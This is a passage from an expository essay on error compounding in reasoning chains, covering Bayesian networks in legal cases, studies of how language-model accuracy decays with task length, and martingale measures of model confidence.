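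The two probabilities can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the notice went out on 20 May, and the model reports that date. If the contract really allows 45 days, the deadline is 16 May. If the period really began on 11 April, the deadline is 11 May. The notice is late in either case, but if the model made both mistakes, the deadline is 26 May and the notice was on time. Suppose the table reflects this with 90% for rows with one false premise and 40% for rows with two or three.

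| | Independent errors | Two premises from one bad page |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises true | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| Two or three premises false | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Late, if sent on 3 May | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Late, if sent on 20 May | 98.2% | 97.4% |

When steps share a source, their errors occur together more often. More of the model's chains are then free of error than if the steps had no shared source, but nearly four times as many contain at least two errors. If one error seldom changes the answer and two often do, the answer becomes less reliable even though more chains are error-free.

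The shared page also affects what a reader should conclude from a mistake. If the errors were independent, finding that the start date was wrong would leave the probability that the period is 30 days at 95%. With the shared page, the mistake shows that the page was illegible, and that probability drops to 50%. Confirming the start date would instead raise it from 95% to 97%. A chain with arrows only from each step to the next has no node for this common cause.

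### Evidence that meets and explanations that compete

A single chain also leaves out separate lines of evidence for the same claim. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) gives an example in which a suspect's DNA matches a partial profile that one person in 100 has, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 100. An eyewitness also identifies the suspect, with a ratio of 5. If the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given whether the suspect left the DNA, their ratios multiply to 500.

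If the witness already knew about the DNA match, the network needs an arrow from the match to the testimony. Fenton and Neil assume that this knowledge makes the witness more likely to identify the suspect, whether or not the suspect left the DNA, and the combined ratio falls to 300. But if this witness fails to recognise the suspect, that is stronger evidence against the suspect than the same failure by a witness who didn't know about the match. The combined ratio is then about 14 rather than about 56.

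Separate lines of evidence may support intermediate claims, which then bear on the same conclusion. Di Bello's example is *State v. Evans*, a Connecticut case in which the prosecution alleged that Evans shot Reginald May outside May's apartment in July 2017. Video showed a man leave a dark SUV, walk towards the building and return about four minutes later. May's brother and girlfriend identified the man as Evans, and the SUV resembled his. Eleven days after the shooting, a gun turned up in a nature park, and tests linked it to the crime. Evans's phone had connected to a mast near the park the day after the shooting.

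A simple network draws an arrow from guilt to each item. Di Bello's illustrative ratios are 3 for the identification, 5 for the SUV, 4 for the phone and 2 each for the gun and the video. Multiplied together, they give 240, which would raise a 1% probability of guilt to about 71%.

Di Bello's refined network leaves out the video and adds two intermediate claims, that Evans was near the scene and that he disposed of the gun. The formula for cascaded evidence then applies to each route separately. Suppose Evans was certain to be near the scene if guilty and had a 10% chance of being there if innocent. Suppose too that he had a 50% chance of leaving the gun in the park if guilty and a 1% chance if innocent. If the same illustrative ratios measure support for the intermediate claims, the identification and the SUV together have a ratio of 15 for presence but only about 6 for guilt. The gun and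 phone together have a ratio of 8 for disposal and about 4 for guilt.

The likelihood ratios for the two routes multiply to about 26, which raises a 1% probability of guilt to 21%. Without the intermediate claims, the ratios for the same four items would have multiplied to 120 and raised the probability to 55%. The weakest step in each route limits how much that route can raise the probability, but independent routes together still raise it more than either does alone.

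The third pattern is *explaining away*, in which evidence for one explanation makes another less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network for an alcohol test, where the result depends on the driver's alcohol level and the test's accuracy. Suppose 10% of the drivers tested are over the limit and 5% of devices are faulty. A working device is always right, and a faulty one always gives a positive result. Out of 1,000 drivers, 145 test positive, of whom 100 are over the limit. The other 45 are sober drivers who used a faulty device.

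A driver who tests positive therefore has a 69% chance of being over the limit. If the police then discover that the device was faulty, the chance falls back to 10%. If a blood test instead confirms that the driver was over the limit, the chance that the device was faulty falls from 34% to 5%. Drinking and faulty devices are independent before the test, but after a positive result, evidence for one makes the other less likely. This can't happen in a single line of claims, because no claim in the line has two parents.

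### Sacco, Vanzetti and Wigmore's charts

In 1921 a Massachusetts jury convicted Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti of murdering a payroll guard during a robbery. The state executed them in 1927, and people still dispute their guilt. *A probabilistic analysis of the Sacco and Vanzetti evidence* (Kadane and Schum, 1996) uses subjective probabilities to analyze the whole case.

They started from a method that Wigmore published in 1913. A *Wigmore chart* begins with a numbered list of propositions. Lines connect each item of evidence, through intermediate claims, to a point that the law requires someone to prove. Wigmore marked the strength of each connection in words or symbols, but he had no way to combine these strengths.

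Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, reports that he and Kadane used 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 from later years. They judged that 164 items bore directly on one of the three points that the prosecution had to prove. The other 231 were *ancillary*, meaning that they bore on the strength of other evidence. The finished chart had 28 sectors. The only point in dispute was whether Sacco, with Vanzetti's help, had shot Berardelli.

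A factory worker called Peiser testified to seeing Sacco at the scene from a window, but another worker testified that Peiser had dived under a workbench when the shooting started. Peiser's position affects how likely Peiser was to give this testimony if Sacco was not there, though it does not bear directly on who fired. Schum argues that the probabilities should be based on ancillary evidence of this kind, since no statistics exist for events that happened once.

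Another prosecution witness, Wade, would say only that one man at the scene looked like Sacco. If Sacco was there, then someone who looked like him was certainly there, so Wade's testimony adds something only to the extent that Peiser may be wrong. Some of the firearms evidence, by contrast, was stronger when combined with Peiser's testimony than when the two were judged separately. The prosecution claimed that the fatal bullet came from Sacco's pistol, but someone else could have fired the pistol. Peiser also testified that Sacco fired a weapon. If Sacco fired that pistol during the crime, the match between bullet and pistol counts for much more.

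Some of these combinations were too complicated to work out by hand, so Kadane and Schum used network software. They also repeated the analysis with different probabilities to represent different beliefs about the witnesses. Schum describes the results as endings to different "stories" about the evidence. Each ending depends on the beliefs behind it, so the analysis is most useful for finding which disagreements matter.

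### Reusable structures and the Sally Clark case

Building a new network from scratch for every trial is slow and leaves much room for arbitrary choices. In 2013 Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and David Lagnado proposed a set of *idioms*, small structures that recur in legal arguments. One gives a piece of evidence two parents, the hypothesis and the accuracy of the evidence, as in the alcohol test. Another handles pieces of evidence that depend on each other. For example, if two security cameras point at the same spot and a passer-by resembles the defendant, both will record the resemblance, so the second recording adds little. Other idioms connect motive and opportunity to guilt. In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (2018), Fenton, Neil and colleagues used idioms to model an entire Dutch case.

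Fenton and Neil also built a network for the case of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in such a family was 1 in 8,543, and squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring treats the deaths as independent, but brothers share genes and a home. The network represents this possible dependence with an arrow from the cause of the first death to the cause of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports how the probability of guilt changed as Fenton and Neil added the evidence.

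| Evidence added, in order | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Bruising on the first child | 29% |
| No sign of disease in the first child | 31% |
| Bruising on the second child | 69% |
| No sign of disease in the second child | 70% |

Evidence emerged during the appeal that the first child had shown signs of disease. When Fenton and Neil changed that one entry, the probability of guilt fell from 70% to about 0.5%, though these percentages depend on the probabilities in the tables. The new finding makes a natural first death much more likely, which in turn makes a natural second death more likely. Multiplying separate figures for the two deaths would have left out this connection.

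### A paradox about twins

Legal scholars have used puzzles to argue that probability theory conflicts with legal reasoning. In one, a reliable witness sees someone who looks exactly like the defendant, Fred, running from a crime scene, but Fred has an identical twin. The testimony is plainly relevant, but the witness would be just as likely to give it if the twin had been there instead of Fred. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which makes the testimony appear worthless.

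In *Challenging claims that probability theory is incompatible with legal reasoning* (2019), De Zoete, Fenton, Noguchi and Lagnado reply that such puzzles depend on combining several hypotheses into one. According to the paper's summary, the paradoxes "vanish" in a network that represents the hypotheses separately. The twin puzzle leaves out the possibility that the culprit was neither Fred nor his brother.

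In *Problems with the Likelihood Ratio method for determining probative value of evidence*, Fenton (2016) works through a similar case with DNA. Fred's profile matches a sample from the scene, and one person in 10,000 has that profile. His twin, Joe, has it too. Suppose that before the match, Fred, Joe and some other person were equally likely to be the source. The match almost rules out the other person, and the probability that Fred is the source rises from 33% to just under 50%.

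The DNA match is equally likely whether Fred or Joe is the source, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Comparing Fred with everyone else gives a ratio of about 2. If Joe has a good alibi, which reduces his prior to 2% and leaves the rest equally divided between Fred and the other person, the match makes it about 96% likely that Fred is the source, and the ratio for Fred against everyone else rises to about 25. The ratio therefore depends on which alternatives Fred is compared with and how likely each was before the match.

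This resolves the puzzle, though a list of all the possibilities would work as well as a network. A network becomes more useful as the number of hypotheses grows. In another puzzle, a murder suspect was seen driving into a small town before the killing. The prosecution says he went to commit murder, and the defence says he was visiting his mother. The drive is equally probable on both accounts, but it raises the probability that he was in the town, where he had to be if he was guilty.

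The choice of hypotheses affected the case against Barry George for the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando. The main evidence was one particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. An expert later estimated that the chance of finding it was 1 in 100 on either side's account, and George won an appeal in 2007. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the expert had not compared the same pair of hypotheses throughout, so the resulting ratio of 1 was meaningless. This is not evidence that George was guilty, but it means that nobody had established how strongly the particle supported either side.

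### Objections to networks for whole cases

A common objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Di Bello quotes the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who write that even figures from data are "just more evidence, which itself must be interpreted". Schum's answer is to base each judgement on ancillary evidence. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) argues that subjective probabilities can make a trial more transparent. Analysts can also change the doubtful figures and see whether the conclusion still holds. But Di Bello points out that probabilities can be consistent with each other and still have little support from the evidence.

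In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen explore networks without numbers, which judges could use to double-check their own reasoning. Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision, and the diagram can still show that two items of evidence share a source, but not how much that matters. Nor does an arrow from guilt to an item of evidence show whether the item counts for or against guilt, because that depends on the missing probability table.

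Networks also need many numbers, though far fewer than a full list of combinations. The notice network with the scanned page has five claims and needs 14 probabilities, compared with 31 for the full list. A network of twenty claims with at most three parents each needs at most 160, compared with more than a million. Claims with many parents cause the difficulty, since a conclusion that depends directly on ten premises has a table with 1,024 rows. Calculation can also become infeasible in large networks, although Fenton and Neil note that efficient methods exist for many of them.

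The results also depend on the network's structure. One extra arrow reduced the combined ratio in the DNA example from 500 to 300, and two analysts may well disagree about whether to draw it. Idioms limit such choices but don't eliminate them. In *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging*, Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019) propose building a separate network for each side's argument, then comparing or averaging the networks. This avoids forcing incompatible stories into one diagram, but the average depends on how much weight each network gets.

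Di Bello's own objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. He questions whether an ordinary network can express the reasoning in a case like *Evans*. The video shows what someone did but not who it was. The identification and the SUV link that person to Evans, but do not place Evans anywhere without the video. The conclusion that Evans was near the scene comes from an identity: the man in the video was near the scene, and Evans is that man.

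An analyst can write this principle into a table by giving the conclusion a probability of 100% whenever both premises are true. But the table then covers only this man and this video, while the principle applies to any person under any description. The ballistics evidence is even harder to place because it bears on the connection between two claims, supporting the inference that whoever disposed of the gun was probably the killer. An analyst can add a node for that connection, but the diagram no longer shows how the argument works.

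Di Bello does not blame probability theory for this. He recommends combining it with a logical language that can refer to people and objects and state when two descriptions are of the same one. Such systems exist, including *multi-entity Bayesian networks*, but their developers did not design them for legal evidence. His examples show that ordinary networks can give the right probabilities in a simple case if the analyst has already noticed every pair of descriptions that refers to the same person or object, but in a larger case an analyst may miss one.

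### From written reasoning to a network

Some systems try to build graphs from a model's reasoning, but a chain of thought leaves out much of the information needed to build a Bayesian network. The order of the steps does not determine the network's arrows. In the notice example, the sending date comes third in the text but does not depend on the first two steps. A model may also rely on an earlier claim without mentioning it, or mention one that has no effect on its answer.

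Shared causes are even less likely to appear. The four steps don't show that two of them came from the same bad scan. The same model also wrote all four, so a misread question or a mistaken belief from training could affect every step. Someone building the network would have to add nodes for these causes and estimate how often they occur.

A model tends to treat its earlier steps as fact, so its text also seldom covers the cases in which a premise is false. A reader gets some idea of how likely the conclusion is if all the premises are true, but the other seven rows of the table remain blank. Those rows account for the difference between the all-steps probability and the answer probability.

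Finally, the model's reasoning may depend on an unstated assumption that two things are the same. The postmark of 3 May matters only if the envelope contained the notice that the contract requires. If it contained a different letter, the conclusion could be wrong even if every sentence about the postmark were true.

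## How accuracy falls with length in language models

A chain of thought seldom contains enough information to work out how probable its answer is, but researchers can measure how often models are right as their output gets longer. A well-known argument predicts that accuracy must collapse. If a model has a probability e of making an error at each token, the probability that n tokens contain no error is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, 100 tokens are free of error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun popularised the argument in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An *autoregressive* model generates each token from the tokens before it.)

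The formula is the product rule with the same factor at every token, so it assumes that the chance of an error, given that all earlier tokens are correct, is constant. It gives the probability of a correct answer only if a single error always ruins the answer (β = 0).

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that some tokens are much riskier than others. They call a token *key* if getting it right depends on distant context or general knowledge, as with a factual claim or a change of topic. Grammar and the nearby text largely determine the other tokens, which the model rarely gets wrong. If k of the n tokens are key, with error rate d, and the rest have a much lower error rate r, then

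p(correct) ≈ (1 − d)^k × (1 − r)^(n − k).

How quickly accuracy falls depends on how k grows with n. The table assumes that the model gets 1% of key tokens wrong and all the others right.

| Number of key tokens | No error in 1,000 tokens | No error in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 9% of tokens | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% |
| Always 50 | 61% | 61% |

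Arbuzov and colleagues mostly cite evidence about the share of key tokens in a text. In one study they rely on, about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. But if the share stays at 9%, accuracy still decays exponentially, though more slowly. The much gentler decay in the last two rows requires the share to shrink as the text gets longer, as they hypothesize it does. The error rate on the other tokens must also keep falling, because even a rate of one in 10,000 leaves only a 37% chance of getting 10,000 tokens right.

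Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on one benchmark, and that they argued for their decay curves rather than fitting them to data. Also, a token that depends on distant context does not necessarily decide the answer, while a digit in a sum may depend only on the line above it and still make the total wrong. Their reply shows that the collapse is not inevitable, but it cannot be used to predict how fast accuracy will fall.

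### Step accuracy and task length

The same formula looks less gloomy when applied to steps and turned around. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistake falls to a chosen level s. If each step is correct with probability p, the chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives

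H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task a model can feasibly complete ten times as long, though the gain would look negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can complete is still growing quickly. They present the formula as an illustration, since it assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves.

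### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the result. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

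Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), first answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that chance would have been 86% after 15 turns.

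Sinha and colleagues also measured *turn accuracy*, which is how often the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. It fell as the turns went on. This could have happened because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100.

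Both explanations were partly right. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains another mistake.

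Earlier errors did not reduce later accuracy in Qwen3 models trained to think before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The reasoning from earlier turns is also removed from the conversation, which may help by making the model work on each new turn afresh. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

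Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after its first one, cannot lower the all-steps probability, which depends only on the model's accuracy after an error-free history. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time after a correct history and 90% of the time once it has made any error. Its chance of completing 50 turns without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Multiplying its average accuracy on each of the 50 turns would give only 23%, because those averages include turns that came after an error. Self-conditioning can lower the answer probability, however, because it makes the model less likely to recover from a mistake.

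Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures by AI agents on three benchmarks whose tasks are more realistic than keeping a running total, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a task was correct.

In another experiment, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than about six. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 with at least 80% accuracy. Newer models have since replaced both. If the product rule held, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. The rule may not apply here, though, because numbers can be added in any order, so the steps need not form a chain.

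### Predicted and actual decay

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared actual accuracy with the product rule's prediction. The benchmark gives a model an exact procedure to follow, with correct outputs of up to about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. If every entry in the output has the same chance of being right, the logarithm of accuracy should fall in a straight line as the output gets longer. Ye and colleagues drew that line from results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and accuracy at greater lengths was generally below it.

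Two of the tasks count an output as correct only if every entry is right. In one, the model follows a route from city to city, and in the other it tracks where a story character believes an object is. The predictions in this table extrapolate from each model's accuracy at the middle level to the average length of the longest outputs.

| Task and model | Accuracy at about 2,000 tokens | Predicted for the longest outputs | Actual |
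|---|---|---|---|
| Route, GPT-4o | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| Route, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 89% | 81% |
| Beliefs, GPT-4o | 77% | 36% | 0% |
| Beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 26% | 28% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so chance could explain some of the gaps, but not GPT-4o's fall to zero on the second task. Ye and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro roughly followed the straight line on both tasks. Both models are old, and newer ones may start to fail only at much greater lengths.

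Self-conditioning does not fully explain the steeper fall. Ye and colleagues also divided the correct output into quarters and had the models write each quarter with the correct earlier quarters provided. Accuracy was still lower in the later quarters. The longer problems also had longer inputs, which grew from about 4,800 tokens to 12,000 on the route task, so the models had more text to search at every step.

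In *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), accuracy falls less than the product of the accuracies on each step would predict. The benchmark has 967 multiple-choice questions that each require four smaller answers, or *hops*. One question asks which party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many different committees of three can be formed from seven people. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then calculate that there are 35 committees, and finally name Fine Gael as the party founded 35 years before 1968.

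Gu and colleagues tested each hop separately, giving the model the correct answers to the earlier hops, and also tested the whole question. Multiplying the four hop accuracies gives a predicted accuracy for the whole question.

| Model | Product, answering directly | Actual, answering directly | Product, reasoning first | Actual, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 49% | 66% | 71% |
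| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 55% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 45% | 65% | 73% |

The product of the hop accuracies underestimates accuracy on the full question in every case. One reason is that a model that gets a hop wrong can still choose the right option, and would do so a quarter of the time by guessing, so β is well above zero. The hop accuracies are also averages over all the questions, so if a model tends to get several hops of the same question wrong, more questions will have no errors than the product implies.

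Another effect works in the opposite direction. Models also have to combine the hops, and the product of the per-hop accuracies doesn't account for mistakes in doing so. Even on questions where models got all four hops right separately, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without reasoning, and about 82% with it.

Gu and colleagues also compared models' performance on a hop when given the correct earlier answers and when given their own. When models answered directly, their error rate on the fourth hop was 33.0% with their own earlier answers, 4.7 percentage points higher than with the correct ones. Most of the errors on that hop therefore did not come from earlier mistakes. With reasoning, the three models in the table got 92% to 93% of third hops right but only 78% to 80% of fourth hops, even with the correct earlier answers. Someone who saw only the models'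 own chains could easily mistake the difficulty of the last hop for accumulated error.

Whether the product is too high or too low therefore depends on the task. It is too high when every step has to be right and steps become less reliable as the task gets longer, as on the route task. It is too low when the answer can still be right after a mistake, or when mistakes tend to occur together.

### Half-lives and time horizons

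AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and testing software, take many kinds of steps that are hard to count, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

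Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple explanation of how success falls as tasks get longer. The *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, with minutes measured in human working time. If the hazard is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

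p(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of the task then squares the probability of success, which is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model at the time, Kwa and colleagues found an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives later METR figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two, so the figures neither confirm nor refute it.

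A ratio below 0.32 would not show that the hazard falls during a task, because the same ratio can arise when the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 160 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 7 minutes and 50% at about 30, a ratio of 0.22. The agent also completes 25% of tasks that take 160 minutes, mostly ones of the easier kind, whereas a single half-life of 30 minutes would predict under 3%. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote.

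A constant hazard would make high reliability very hard to reach. An agent that succeeds half the time on 59-minute tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute. Ord notes that Kwa and colleagues found the 50% and 80% horizons both doubling about every seven months, and METR has since reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Testing for a constant hazard requires the shape of the whole curve of success rate against task length. Growth rates are not enough, because the two horizons would grow at the same rate whatever the curve's shape, as long as better models only stretched it to longer tasks.

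*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes several attempts to find how the hazard changes during a task. Analysts fitted curves with a *shape parameter*, which equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is less than 1 if it falls. One of them, Hamilton, found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

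Zhao shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion, for a reason Ord gives in a footnote. When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the fitted shape parameter is only a lower bound on the shape parameter within a task. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied between tasks, the fitted value was 0.53.

Running the same task more than once can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two one-hour runs carry as much risk as one two-hour run, so an agent should be as likely to succeed on both runs of a one-hour task as on a single run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the agent will be more likely to succeed on both short runs than on the long one.

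Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no reliable sign of a falling hazard. The results suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in an older set of records, and for three of the five models that had enough data in a newer set. But none of the newer set's ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

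### The same problem at two lengths

A correlation between length and error is not evidence that errors compound, because hard problems tend to produce long chains. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems, using about 10 steps, and 50% of hard ones, using about 100. Someone who assumed that errors compound would calculate a step accuracy of 99.5% from the easy problems and 99.3% from the hard ones, and might take the close agreement as confirmation. But the same figures could arise if the model either understood a problem at the start or didn't, and the number of steps made no difference.

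Controlled-length studies avoid this by varying the number of steps while keeping the steps alike, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total. Zhao gives a model the same problem at two lengths. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem are identical to its 24-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps cannot come from the difficulty of the problem.

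In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the problem continued to step 48. Three more experiments, one of them with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, also found lower accuracy in longer problems on the steps they shared with shorter ones.

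Errors were also much more likely in the second half of the longer problems than in the first. If they had been equally likely in both halves, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower, so accuracy fell far more steeply than the product rule predicts, even though every step was of the same kind.

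Zhao traced much of the effect to the length of the lists. When Qwen3-8B received the longer lists but had to report only the first 24 results, its accuracy on those steps fell by 11.5 points, although the extra entries added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for all 48 results made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the fall, and asking for more results also mattered. A model may have trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or it may make more mistakes because it writes more reasoning, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

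Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct result of step 24. Error rates returned to about the level of the first 24 steps of a short problem. Splitting a long chain into separate problems can therefore restore accuracy, but only if someone has checked the result the second part starts from.

The test covered only two open models on one artificial task, and the effect may be larger or smaller for agents doing real work. But a software task that takes a person two hours may well involve more files and longer instructions from the start than one that takes an hour. If so, an agent would be more likely to fail in the first hour of the longer task than in the shorter one, and METR's curves would partly measure that difference rather than accumulated errors.

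## Whether models' own confidence follows the chain

When a model becomes less accurate over a chain of reasoning, the errors do less harm if its confidence falls too. Researchers can measure that confidence partway through the chain in several ways, but these methods estimate different things.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Asks the model how sure it is of a step or of the answer | The probability of whichever claim the question names |
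| Token probabilities | Cuts the chain short and reads off the probability the model gives to a particular answer | That answer's probability, given the chain so far |
| Forced answers | Cuts the chain short and makes the model answer at once, often several times | The chance that an answer given now would be right |
| Continuations | Has the model finish the chain many times | The prefix success probability |
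| Probes | Trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Whatever the classifier learned to predict, such as whether a step is right |

Forced answers and continuations give these probabilities only if someone can check whether the answers are correct. Otherwise the researcher can measure only how often the answers agree, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

None of the five methods gives the all-steps probability directly. A researcher can calculate it with the chain rule by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, if each probability assumes that the earlier steps are correct. The change in a model's confidence after a step shows how much weight the model gave that step. If the model's probability that the notice was late rises from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the model has treated the step as evidence with a likelihood ratio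 of 4, though the step may deserve more or less weight.

### Confidence should not drift in a known direction

Someone who expects to be more confident of a claim tomorrow should already be more confident today. Suppose a model is 60% confident that the notice was late and is about to read the postmark. It thinks there is a 70% chance of finding a date in May, which would raise its confidence to 80%. By the rule of total probability, an earlier date must then lower its confidence to about 13%, because

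0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.13 ≈ 0.6.

The model's confidence can change, but the possible rises and falls must average to zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

The same demand is reasonable for a model that learns only by thinking. In Garrabrant and colleagues' market for beliefs, traders could profit from any share whose price would predictably rise.

The rule applies to a fixed claim, such as "the notice was late", not to the model's confidence in whichever answer it currently prefers. After reading the postmark, the model will prefer either "late" with 80% confidence or "on time" with 87%, so its confidence in its preferred answer will average 82%. This rise from 60% is predictable and isn't a mistake. The probability that all steps so far are correct can also fall predictably, because each new step changes the claim.

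Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, apply this distinction to deciding when a model should stop reasoning. A perfect forecast of whether the final answer will be right cannot be expected to rise or fall as the chain continues, even when further reasoning is harmful. The chance that an answer given now would be right may be expected to do either. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping is the current answer's chance of being right minus the final answer's. For example, suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right. Stopping now would raise the first chain's expected accuracy by 25 percentage points and lower the second's by the same amount.

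### The martingale score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned the rule into a measurement in *Martingale Score*. They had a judge model, GPT-4o, read each stage of another model's reasoning and rate how strongly the text favoured a claim, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. The slope is the *martingale score*, and for a coherent reasoner it should be zero on average. With a score of 0.1, a belief at 80% will on average move five percentage points further upwards in the next step than one at 30%. They call a positive score *belief entrenchment*.

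The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of system prompt. The questions involved forecasts of real events, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept conference papers. Of the 54 combinations that used chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for forum posts. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall, with an average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no prompt.

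Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the judge rates an early belief too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. Writing style is a more serious possibility. A model that opens with balanced language and ends with a firm verdict would get a positive score even if its underlying probabilities never changed.

We also can't tell from a positive slope which belief was wrong. The later one may be too extreme, as the word "entrenchment" implies, or the earlier one may have been too cautious. On forecasts, He and colleagues found that combinations with martingale scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, which somewhat supports the first explanation. Models with a martingale score of about 0.04 did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. This is a correlation across combinations, and it did not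 hold up for paper decisions.

A score of zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. A model that never changes its mind scores zero, and so does one that raises every belief by ten points regardless of the evidence. The second model breaks the rule, but its shift doesn't affect the slope because it is the same for every question.

### Rising confidence on solutions known to be correct

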